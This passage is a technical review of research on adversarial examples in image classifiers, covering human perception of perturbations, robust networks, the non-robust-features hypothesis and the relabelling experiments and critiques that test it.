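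If the four sizes were equally common, each person judged 24 pairs at an ε of 2. Someone with a 52 per cent chance of choosing the predicted image would choose it in 12.5 of those pairs on average, and someone guessing would choose it in 12. The experiment could detect this difference because it had nearly 400 participants. One person would need about 2,500 trials for the difference to reach two standard errors.

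Inattention doesn't explain the gap either. Inattentive participants choose each image half the time, which pulls the average towards 50 per cent. But participants would have to guess on about 94 per cent of all trials to bring the average from 85.3 per cent down to 52, and the experiment removed anyone who failed two of the eight attention checks.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The direction of the shift supports this, because a perturbation that meant nothing to people would leave their choices at 50 per cent whichever question they answered. But networks give these patterns much more weight than people do, enough for the perturbation to outweigh the object in the photograph. The perturbation sways people only when the object has no bearing on their choice, and when they had to name the object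 in a single image, they made few errors even at an ε of 16.

The way the perturbations were computed may also have favoured agreement between models and people. A perturbation that works on six networks at once has to rely on patterns that all six respond to, and those patterns may be the most likely to influence people too. Zhou and Firestone had made a similar complaint about the 2018 study, because its blurring layer built part of human vision into the attack. Veerabadran and colleagues also used such a layer, but did not detect a reliable increase in human bias from it.

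### Larger shifts from robust models

The perturbations in those experiments came mostly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also computed perturbations on robust models and got far stronger effects. They used four versions of ResNet50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different strengths. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab.

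The researchers limited the 2-norm of each perturbation rather than the largest change to any value (ε). Their main limit was 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to changing every value in the image by nearly 20 levels. The difference between two unrelated photographs typically has a 2-norm of about 130. The researchers call 30 small because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects.

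At this limit, perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people. With perturbations from the best robust model, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named the original object. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

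The shift towards a chosen category began at smaller perturbation sizes. With the best robust model, people picked the target category on more than 10 per cent of trials once the size limit reached 9, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 6 levels. Of the three robust models, the one with the weakest adversarial training produced perturbations that had the least effect on people. The most strongly trained model was slightly less efficient than the one in the middle.

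In the 2018 study people only glimpsed each image, but here the effect was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The picture had probably changed enough to show something else, since a longer look would likely have corrected a misreading. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same kind of change in some of the images that their robust model misclassified. In such cases it is misleading to say that the perturbation fooled people, because they may be accurately describing what the altered picture shows.

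Both kinds of network can be used to generate perturbations that alter their own answers, but only perturbations from the robust networks strongly alter people's. Even so, Gaziv and colleagues needed perturbations about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust network of the same type.

Their result for the ordinary network doesn't count as a failure to replicate the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, because the tasks differ too much. A person who sees a single image of a dog and has nine labels to choose from will nearly always answer "dog", so a bias that shifts choices by 2 points in a forced comparison would probably not be detectable. The 2018 and 2023 experiments on subtle perturbations share several researchers, so the most direct check would be for an independent team to repeat the paired task.

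Work on animals offers indirect support. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible perturbations to raise the activity of chosen sites in the visual cortex of macaques, but they measured neural responses rather than the animals' judgments.

### Images at the boundary between categories

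Later studies generated whole images near the boundaries between networks' categories instead of perturbing photographs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this with handwritten digits. They steered a diffusion model towards digits to which one network assigned equal probabilities of being, say, a 3 or a 7, or which one network labelled 3 and another labelled 7. After removing 154 of their 400 participants for failing checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

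For nearly 80 per cent of the images, at least four out of five answers were one of the two intended digits. The networks' boundaries therefore predicted fairly well which digits people would see, but not which images they would disagree about. For one network, VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08. After the researchers trained VGG on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, so disagreement among people was evidently predictable once the network had learned from their answers.

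Wei and colleagues then tried to make individuals disagree. They trained a separate network on each of 18 people's answers and generated images that the two members of a pair should read as different digits. Compared with the first set of images, pairs split between the two intended digits 3 percentage points more often. When they split, each person gave the answer intended for them 12 percentage points more often. Both gains were modest, and they came from new images rather than small changes to existing ones.

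The same approach gives a harder test of the robust models that had looked humanlike. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust networks two at a time and searched for images that the two classified differently, such as one that the first labelled "lion" and the second "race car". They searched among the outputs of an image generator, so every result contained something that looked like an object. Sixty people each judged a share of the 1,008 images, with ten people per image. They chose between the two labels with no time limit.

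Each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average over all four had to be about 50 per cent, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and each human answer matched exactly one of them. But one network could still have matched people far more often than the others. In a simulation where people shared one network's category boundaries, that network matched them more than 85 per cent of the time. With real people, no network stood out in this way, even on images where all ten people agreed.

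Reznik and colleagues avoided the problem in a further comparison, giving the same images to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The networks that best withstood attacks agreed with people no more than the others did.

This is compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. When they changed a photograph by following a robust model's gradient, people's answers often changed with the model's. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which robust models disagree, so at least one model must disagree with any given person. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers constant only within a small distance of its training photographs, and most of these generated images are probably much farther away.

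## The non-robust-features hypothesis and the training experiments behind it

A perturbation of 2 levels barely shifts people's choices but often determines a network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such perturbations alter patterns that help classify natural images but make no sense to people. It calls these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so a faint statistical pattern is as useful to it as a tail or a pair of ears.

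Many earlier accounts treated adversarial examples as flaws caused by too little training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On that view, better models might remove the vulnerability. The non-robust-features hypothesis implies that fixing flaws won't be enough, because even a model without them would learn whatever predicts the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) added in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out flaws as a further cause. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not exploit useful features "adversarial bugs".

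### Definitions

The formal definitions cover the case of two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, scaled so that its average over natural images is 0 and its variance is 1. It might measure how furry the image looks, or it might be a sum of pixel values that nobody would think of computing. Its usefulness is the average, over natural images x and their labels, of the label times the feature:

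usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

A feature is ρ-useful if this average is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0. Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has chosen, for each image, the allowed perturbation δ that does the most damage:

robust usefulness = E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

A feature is γ-robustly useful if this second average is at least γ. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above 0, but its second average is below 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

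In this framework a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. Ordinary training puts weight on any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attacker has perturbed the input, so it penalises weight on features that the attacker can reverse.

These definitions reflect human perception only in the set of allowed perturbations, which researchers choose because they expect people to ignore changes of that size.

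### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already used a simple model to show how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Here is an example in the same style. An image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is nearly worthless, since its sign matches the label only 50.8 per cent of the time. The average of all the pixels is much better, because averaging divides the noise by √10,000, or 100:

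average = 0.02 × label + noise with standard deviation 0.01

The label's effect is now twice the size of the noise, so the sign of the average is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label. The shift is a twenty-fifth of the noise in one pixel, so no pixel looks unusual. But the average moves from 0.02 to −0.02 times the label, and accuracy drops to 2.3 per cent.

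*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula that connects this example to the definitions. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus a penalty proportional to ε. Whether the feature is robust therefore depends on how much the attacker may change. The average, scaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.89. At an ε of 0.04 the penalty is 1.79, which leaves a robust usefulness of about −0.89. At an ε of 0.01 the penalty is 0.45, so the same feature counts as robust.

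Tsipras and colleagues' model also contains one strong pixel, which equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite the rest of the time. A shift of 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this pixel is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. To do better on clean images, a classifier has to use the weak pixels too. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier that gets 99 per cent of clean images right can get at most 19 per cent right when an attacker may shift each pixel by twice its average. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution of the images.

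### Removing non-robust features from a training set

Real photographs may not resemble this model, so Ilyas and colleagues checked whether they contain useful non-robust features. They built altered training sets, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on ordinary images. They used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, whose photographs fall into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

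Ilyas and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to make the first altered set, which they describe as "robustified". For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps, until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. Each result is a model metamer of the first image, since it shares the features that the robust network uses. Everything else in it comes from the randomly chosen image and so has no systematic connection with the label.

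They trained a new network on the robustified set without adversarial training. It classified 85.4 per cent of the original test images correctly, and 48.2 per cent when they were attacked. The attacker could make changes with a 2-norm of up to 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size is equivalent to changing every value by slightly more than 1 level. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3 per cent without an attack and 4.5 per cent with one.

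To check whether the procedure itself had made the network robust, the team repeated it with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The pictures in this control set tend to look like the randomly chosen starting images, so their labels appear to be wrong. A network trained on them classified 87.7 per cent of clean test images correctly but only 0.8 per cent under attack. The robustness must therefore have come from the features the robust network had selected.

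These results show that vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method. But training on the robustified set protects a network much less than adversarial training, which kept 82.5 per cent accuracy under the same attack. Part of the shortfall arises because ordinary test images differ from the robustified training images. The new network kept 62.5 per cent accuracy when the test images were robustified too.

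### Training on wrong labels

The control set suggests that a network can learn a great deal from pictures that look mislabelled. However, an ordinary network also uses robust features, so the control pictures may contain both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues designed two more training sets to isolate the non-robust ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" took each training image, chose a new label for it, and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label. It then trained a fresh network on only the perturbed images, paired with their new labels. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2 of its 256 levels.

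In the random-label set, a random draw decided each image's new label. In the fixed-rule set, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". A person leafing through either set would see almost nothing but mistakes, and could hardly learn what a deer looks like from cats labelled "deer". Yet the networks trained on these sets did well on ordinary test images with their correct labels:

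| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-rule labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less clear, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in it. Unless the team rebalanced the test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. The networks probably did not succeed by favouring "dog", since it is not the most common label in either relabelled set, but the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

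In these sets, only the perturbation consistently connects an image with the right meaning of its label. If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned the quirk and gained no accuracy on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, in case years of research on the usual test images had inflated the results. The random-label network scored 55 per cent on it and the fixed-rule network 44 per cent.

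### Why the fixed rule is the stronger test

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, gave another possible explanation for the random-label result. A perturbation may push a robust feature slightly towards the new label, too little to change what the picture shows. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to the robust features, so a network could learn from that slight push.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate leakage with a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. If each image is given a random new label, with "cat" counted as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of the label times the feature is 0. The attack moves each image's feature by 0.1 towards its new label, which raises the average to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a network that learns it will classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

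Now suppose a fixed rule labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". The average starts at −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learns this feature will classify ordinary cats as dogs, so under the fixed rule, robust features lower accuracy on the ordinary test images.

Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 with ten features from a robust linear classifier, which are simple enough to prove robust. A linear classifier that used only these features scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random-label set. The original network scored 63.3 per cent and guessing gives 10 per cent, so these features could account for about a quarter of the network's advantage over chance. (Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88, but that matches the restricted ImageNet result.) The true leakage could be larger, because a deep network might find robust features that a linear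 classifier can't. On the fixed-rule set the same method scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

A further test shows which features the fixed-rule network had learned. It would call a real cat a "deer" if it relied on what is visible in the training pictures, and a "cat" if it relied on the perturbations. It gave the true label for 43.7 per cent of test images and the label required by the rule for 16.2 per cent, so it relied more on the perturbations, even though the visible features also predicted the training labels.

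The pattern reversed when the team rebuilt the fixed-rule set with perturbations from a robust network. Small perturbations can't easily change a robust network's prediction, so little in these images predicted their new labels except the visible features. The network trained on them gave the true label for 5.8 per cent of test images and the label set by the rule for 65.5 per cent. Training on a random-label set made with the robust network gave 25.2 per cent accuracy, which is above chance and fits Goh's account of leakage.

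Goh also found a gap in the definitions. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definitions of useful and non-robust, although its useful part isn't fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such mixtures, but the fixed-rule experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the features were mixtures, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and a network would then learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

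### Replications and a theory of why it works

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no one in the debate failed to replicate the results. Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but Goh reproduced the results on both relabelled datasets, and Nakkiran reproduced them on the one relabelled by a fixed rule.

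Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiments with a different network and the same kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.1 per cent with random labels and 42.8 per cent with the fixed rule. They also added perturbations to images of pure noise, so that the new network never saw a natural image during training. Accuracy then reached 27.9 per cent on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10 per cent, but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10. They suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn features that carry over.

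The same work explains mathematically why apparent noise can teach a network about classes. Training builds a network's weights out of the training images, in effect adding images from one class and subtracting images from the other. In a simple network, the gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also a weighted sum of the training images. An attacker who follows this gradient adds a faint blend of images from one class to the picture and subtracts a faint blend of images from the other. A new network trained on thousands of such pictures can recover the difference between the classes.

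The first proof required training images that are almost unrelated to one another. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, extended the result to any distribution of images, but only for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Both proofs cover only two classes and networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than the networks in the experiments.

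The effect also occurs in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, made random-label versions of five image collections, with an ε of 4. Networks trained on these versions scored 59.2 per cent on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11, and 81.6 per cent on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50. They did not try assigning labels by a fixed rule, so robust features may have leaked into these results.

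Non-robust features that raise accuracy on clean images may fail when image quality changes, even if nobody is attacking the system. On the original tissue slides, an ordinary network was right 88.6 per cent of the time and a robust one 76.1 per cent. When the team altered the slides with blur, noise, contrast changes and other common defects, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent and the robust network's to 45.8 per cent.

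### Why perturbations transfer

Two networks that learn from similar images are likely to pick up many of the same useful features. A perturbation that reverses one of those features for the first network will also reverse it for the second. This would explain why the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues computed on one network also caused errors in another with no training images in common.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five network designs. They trained a network of each design on images perturbed using a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule, then measured how well it classified ordinary images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that classified ordinary images better after training on the relabelled set were also fooled more often.

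The hypothesis predicts this result, but a comparison of five designs can't rule out other causes. Networks built more like a ResNet-50 might both learn better from its perturbations and be easier to fool with them, for reasons that have little to do with the images.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out their hypothesis in a setting simple enough for proofs. Images from each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in many dimensions. The two classes have opposite averages, μ and −μ, and the same spread, which a matrix Σ describes. The most accurate classifier computes

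predicted label = sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which images vary little, so the classifier measures distance relative to the natural variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The attacker is limited by the 2-norm, which weights all directions equally. A step along a direction with little variation can therefore be small in the 2-norm but large in Mahalanobis distance.

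An example with two directions shows this. Along direction A, the class averages are +2 and −2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Along direction B, the averages and noise are a hundred times smaller, at ±0.02 and 0.01. Each direction alone gives 97.7 per cent accuracy. The best classifier uses both, with a hundred times as much weight on B as on A, and reaches 99.8 per cent. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.04, almost all of it along B, cuts that classifier's accuracy to 50 per cent, and one of 0.08 cuts it to 0.2 per cent. A classifier that used only A would fall from 97.7 to 97.3 per cent under an attack of norm 0.08.

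Ilyas and colleagues proved three results about this setting. The first concerns the extra loss an attacker can cause when larger perturbations are penalized instead of capped. For a fixed total variance, this loss is smallest when the images vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures of distance agree up to scale. The second is that adversarial training leaves the learned class averages unchanged but makes the learned spread more equal across directions. In the example, the classifier would treat B as much noisier than it is and mostly ignore it.

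The third result may explain why a robust network's gradients often look more like recognisable objects than an ordinary network's do. In the example, the line between the class averages runs almost exactly along A, while the ordinary classifier's gradient runs almost exactly along B. Following that gradient changes the classifier's answer without making the image look much more like the other class. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over possible class averages, robust training aligns the gradient more closely with the line between the class averages. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from robust networks change what people see, although two Gaussian classes are a very rough stand-in for photographs.

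### What the hypothesis implies for explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human ...". An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

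One common way to explain a model's answer is to map the pixels that most affected it. If the model relied on non-robust features, a faithful map will include patterns that look like noise. Removing those patterns so that the map shows only an animal's ears and tail would hide part of what the model used. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) takes the argument to mean that good explanations may require changing how researchers train models.

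The argument depends on the claim that people can't understand non-robust features, but these experiments didn't test any people. Ilyas and colleagues themselves judged that the relabelled images looked mislabelled, which is reasonable for changes of about 2 levels. But they define a non-robust feature only as one that a small perturbation can reverse, which doesn't settle whether people can perceive it. Veerabadran and colleagues' results suggest that people respond weakly to some of the same patterns.

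A person also doesn't have to see a feature to understand it. In the example with 10,000 pixels, nobody could see that the average was 0.02 higher, but one sentence describes the feature completely. The conclusion holds only if an explanation must show people patterns they recognise, or if the features of real networks are too complicated to describe in another way. The training experiments don't test either possibility.

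It is also unclear how much ordinary networks depend on non-robust features when nobody is attacking them. In the fixed-rule set the two kinds of feature indicate different classes, but in natural images they usually agree. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent, so robust features are enough to classify most of those images. An ordinary network may not use them, though, and its accuracy collapses under attack, which shows that non-robust features can override robust ones.

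Robust training would solve the problem only if people understood the features that remained. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), people often find the features of robust image classifiers easier to interpret, but this is not true for some other kinds of data. Even for images, *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that an attribution map can look more sensible to people while misrepresenting what the model uses. A convincing map from a robust model therefore needs a separate test of its faithfulness.

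## Experiments that limit or dispute the hypothesis

Critics have narrowed the non-robust-features hypothesis but haven't overturned it. They have built perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful, and found that patterns useful under one training method can be nearly useless under another. But researchers who repeated the relabelling experiments got broadly similar results, so the dispute is mostly about how many attacks the hypothesis explains and how much networks rely on non-robust features.

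### Perturbations without useful features

An attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards the label "aeroplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to compute perturbations without such clues. He trained eleven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. Each step of the attack lowered that network's loss for the wrong label and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct one. This favours perturbations that fool only the attacked network.

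Nakkiran then tested whether the perturbations fooled a freshly trained network, and whether a new network could learn from them under the fixed rule, which gives each image the label of the class after its own on the list. The table shows his results at ε = 8.

| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Transferred to a new network | True label, after fixed-rule training | Rule's label, after fixed-rule training |
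|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned to call cats "deer", as a person would from the same pictures. It did so consistently enough that its accuracy on the true labels was worse than random guessing.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result but said their main point still held, since other adversarial examples do exploit useful features. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their earlier comparison of transfer and learning, and the new point fell on the existing trend line. Nakkiran changed only the perturbations, not the network design, and transfer and learning disappeared together. That makes this better evidence of a link between the two than the comparison of five network designs.

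The result for the standard attack in the table also conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, whose fixed-rule network predicted the true label more often than the rule's label. Nakkiran's network predicted the rule's label more often. When he limited the 2-norm instead, the true label was slightly ahead, at 33.2 per cent against 27.3. It therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training which kind of feature a new network relies on more.

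The type of attack matters too. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to many images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that networks learn something useful from randomly relabelled images with universal perturbations, but less than they learn from images with ordinary perturbations.

Perturbations made with Nakkiran's method could be tested on people. If perturbations sway people only through features that people and networks share, these should have no effect on them. Veerabadran and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, computing perturbations that worked on six networks at once.

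Nakkiran also pointed out that the original fixed-rule result implies a way to sabotage training data. An attacker could perturb each image towards the next class and keep its correct label. By symmetry, a network trained on these images would often give ordinary test images the label of the previous class, for example by labelling cats as "birds". A person who checked every training image and label would probably find nothing wrong.

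### Vulnerability from noisy labels and overfitting

Nakkiran's other challenge was a problem with no fragile features. Every image is either all black or all white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel. A simple classifier that averages the pixels can separate the two even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 45 per cent of the range from black to white.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images, 10 per cent of which had the wrong label. After one pass through the images, the network was robust. Once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, an attacker could reverse its answer on almost every test image by changing pixel values by 0.5 per cent of their range, or slightly more than 1 level. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a function that changes sharply between nearly identical images.

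Engstrom and colleagues called this a neat demonstration of what earlier theory had predicted. They added that networks trained on the same images without wrong labels or overfitting did not become vulnerable, so the data still mattered. They said they had never meant to blame the data alone, since some network designs might be unable to learn a dataset's fragile features.

Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, we can construct a second function that gives the same value on every natural image but a different value on images right beside them. This function is just as useful as the first, but a tiny perturbation reverses its value. By the formal definition, every dataset, including the black and white squares, therefore contains useful non-robust features. The claim is meaningful only when it concerns features that networks actually learn,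 and the relabelling experiments provide evidence about those.

### Learning from mistakes without perturbations

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1 per cent test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test images.

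In another version, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels, recognised 91 per cent of real handwritten digits.

Wallace explained both results as distillation, in which one network picks up another's knowledge by training on its outputs. He argued that the relabelling experiments are a special case of this, because the wrong labels come from a trained network and so carry information about what that network has learned. On his account, the perturbations aren't necessary.

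Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis. Their experiments had worked between networks of different designs, so the new network could not have copied the old one's weights. It could only have learned the same features, and those features had to be useful, or the new network would have done badly on ordinary images. They suggested that a half-trained network might link green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass a "frog". A new network trained on that mistake would learn the same link, which would help it recognize real frogs.

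They also argued that labels from a trained network are not enough by themselves. In Nakkiran's dataset, every label is one that the attacked network gives to the perturbed image, yet a new network trained on the dataset learned nothing useful about the true classes, so the content of the images must matter too.

Engstrom and colleagues make the stronger case in this exchange, but Wallace's results limit what the random-label experiment can prove. A green background is a robust feature that anyone can see, so learning from labels that look wrong does not by itself show that a network has learned something fragile or invisible. The fixed-rule experiment avoids this problem.

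### Do other training methods use the same features?

All of these experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful under self-supervised training, which uses images alone. They tested three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of one image, and differently to other images.
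- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove random noise.

They argue that a feature is truly useful only if it works under many training methods, as the features people use presumably would. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to control a classifier's answers. A backdoor is useful for classification in a narrow sense, but it contains no information about cats or dogs.

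The team made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching the internal responses of a robust or an ordinary network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained a network on each version with each of four methods, including supervised training, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal responses and tested it on ordinary images. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached when trained on the original images, and took the lowest of the four results as the feature set's overall score.

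On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training alone.

Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Some of the poor transfer was due to how the team built the attacks. An attack based on the full contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent, but a simplified version that only pushed the network's response away from its response to the original image reduced it to 33.2 per cent.

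These results narrow the claim that non-robust features are useful, but they don't refute it. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a pattern can be useful even if a label-free method doesn't learn it. The comparison also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Training a network to fill in missing patches encourages it to learn what is visible in a picture. That visible content matches the label in the robust version of CIFAR-10, but only a faint pattern does in the non-robust version.

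The non-robust features were still somewhat useful. Contrastive learning scored 0.433 with them on CIFAR-10, or roughly 34 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The backdoor comparison is also imperfect, because non-robust features help with clean images, unlike a planted pattern.

Self-supervised networks have their own non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60 per cent accuracy, while a supervised network reached only 18.7 per cent. So these features depend on the training method as well as the images, which fits poorly with the idea that a photograph contains one fixed set of non-robust features that every network finds.

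Li and colleagues also questioned the robustified training set. Under a stronger attack (ε = 4), a network trained on it was only about 12 per cent accurate. They concluded that robust features in the data aren't enough to make a model robust.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a similar gap. At an ε of 8, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent accuracy, while a network given ordinary training on robustified images kept 2 per cent. To find out why, the researchers used the second network to build another "robustified" set. The new images mostly resembled the random images they started from, as they do when an ordinary network makes them. The second network had evidently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to have none. The researchers suggest that robust features can be made up of many non-robust ones, in which case no dataset can fully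 separate the two.

### Measuring how many attacks exploit useful features

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of perturbation exist, but not how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to measure this. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They assumed that whatever all the copies learn comes from the data, and that anything only one network learns is a quirk of that network.

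Each copy turns an image into a list of class probabilities, and the researchers averaged the four lists. They did this for the original image and again for the perturbed one, then measured how far apart the two averages were (the Jensen–Shannon distance). Finally they divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved:

score = distance between original and perturbed image / typical distance between the two classes

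A score of 1 means perturbing a cat image so that the attacked network classified it as a dog changed the copies' answers as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would. A score near 0 means the copies' answers barely changed, so the perturbation exploited a quirk of the attacked network. The table shows the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting only successful attacks.

| ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring at least 0.1 |
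|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 85.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 99.8% |

At the usual ε limit of 8, nearly every successful attack changed features that the copies shared, but at an ε of 1, nearly two thirds mostly exploited quirks of individual copies. For an adversarially trained network, the share of attacks scoring at least 0.1 was 63.4 per cent at an ε of 8 and 96.5 per cent at 32. This threshold is lenient, since a score of 0.1 is only a tenth of the distance between two classes. The researchers also expect attacks to fall along a continuous range rather than into two separate kinds.

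Two checks support the metric. New networks again learned almost nothing from perturbations built by Nakkiran's method, which have low scores by design. These perturbations were also easy to disrupt. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 85.7 per cent of the images containing them went back to their original label, while 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label.

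The metric still measures transfer between near-identical networks. The copies shared a design, training procedure and training images, so the metric would count a flaw from any of these as a feature of the data. Networks of a different design, trained on different photographs, would give a stricter test.

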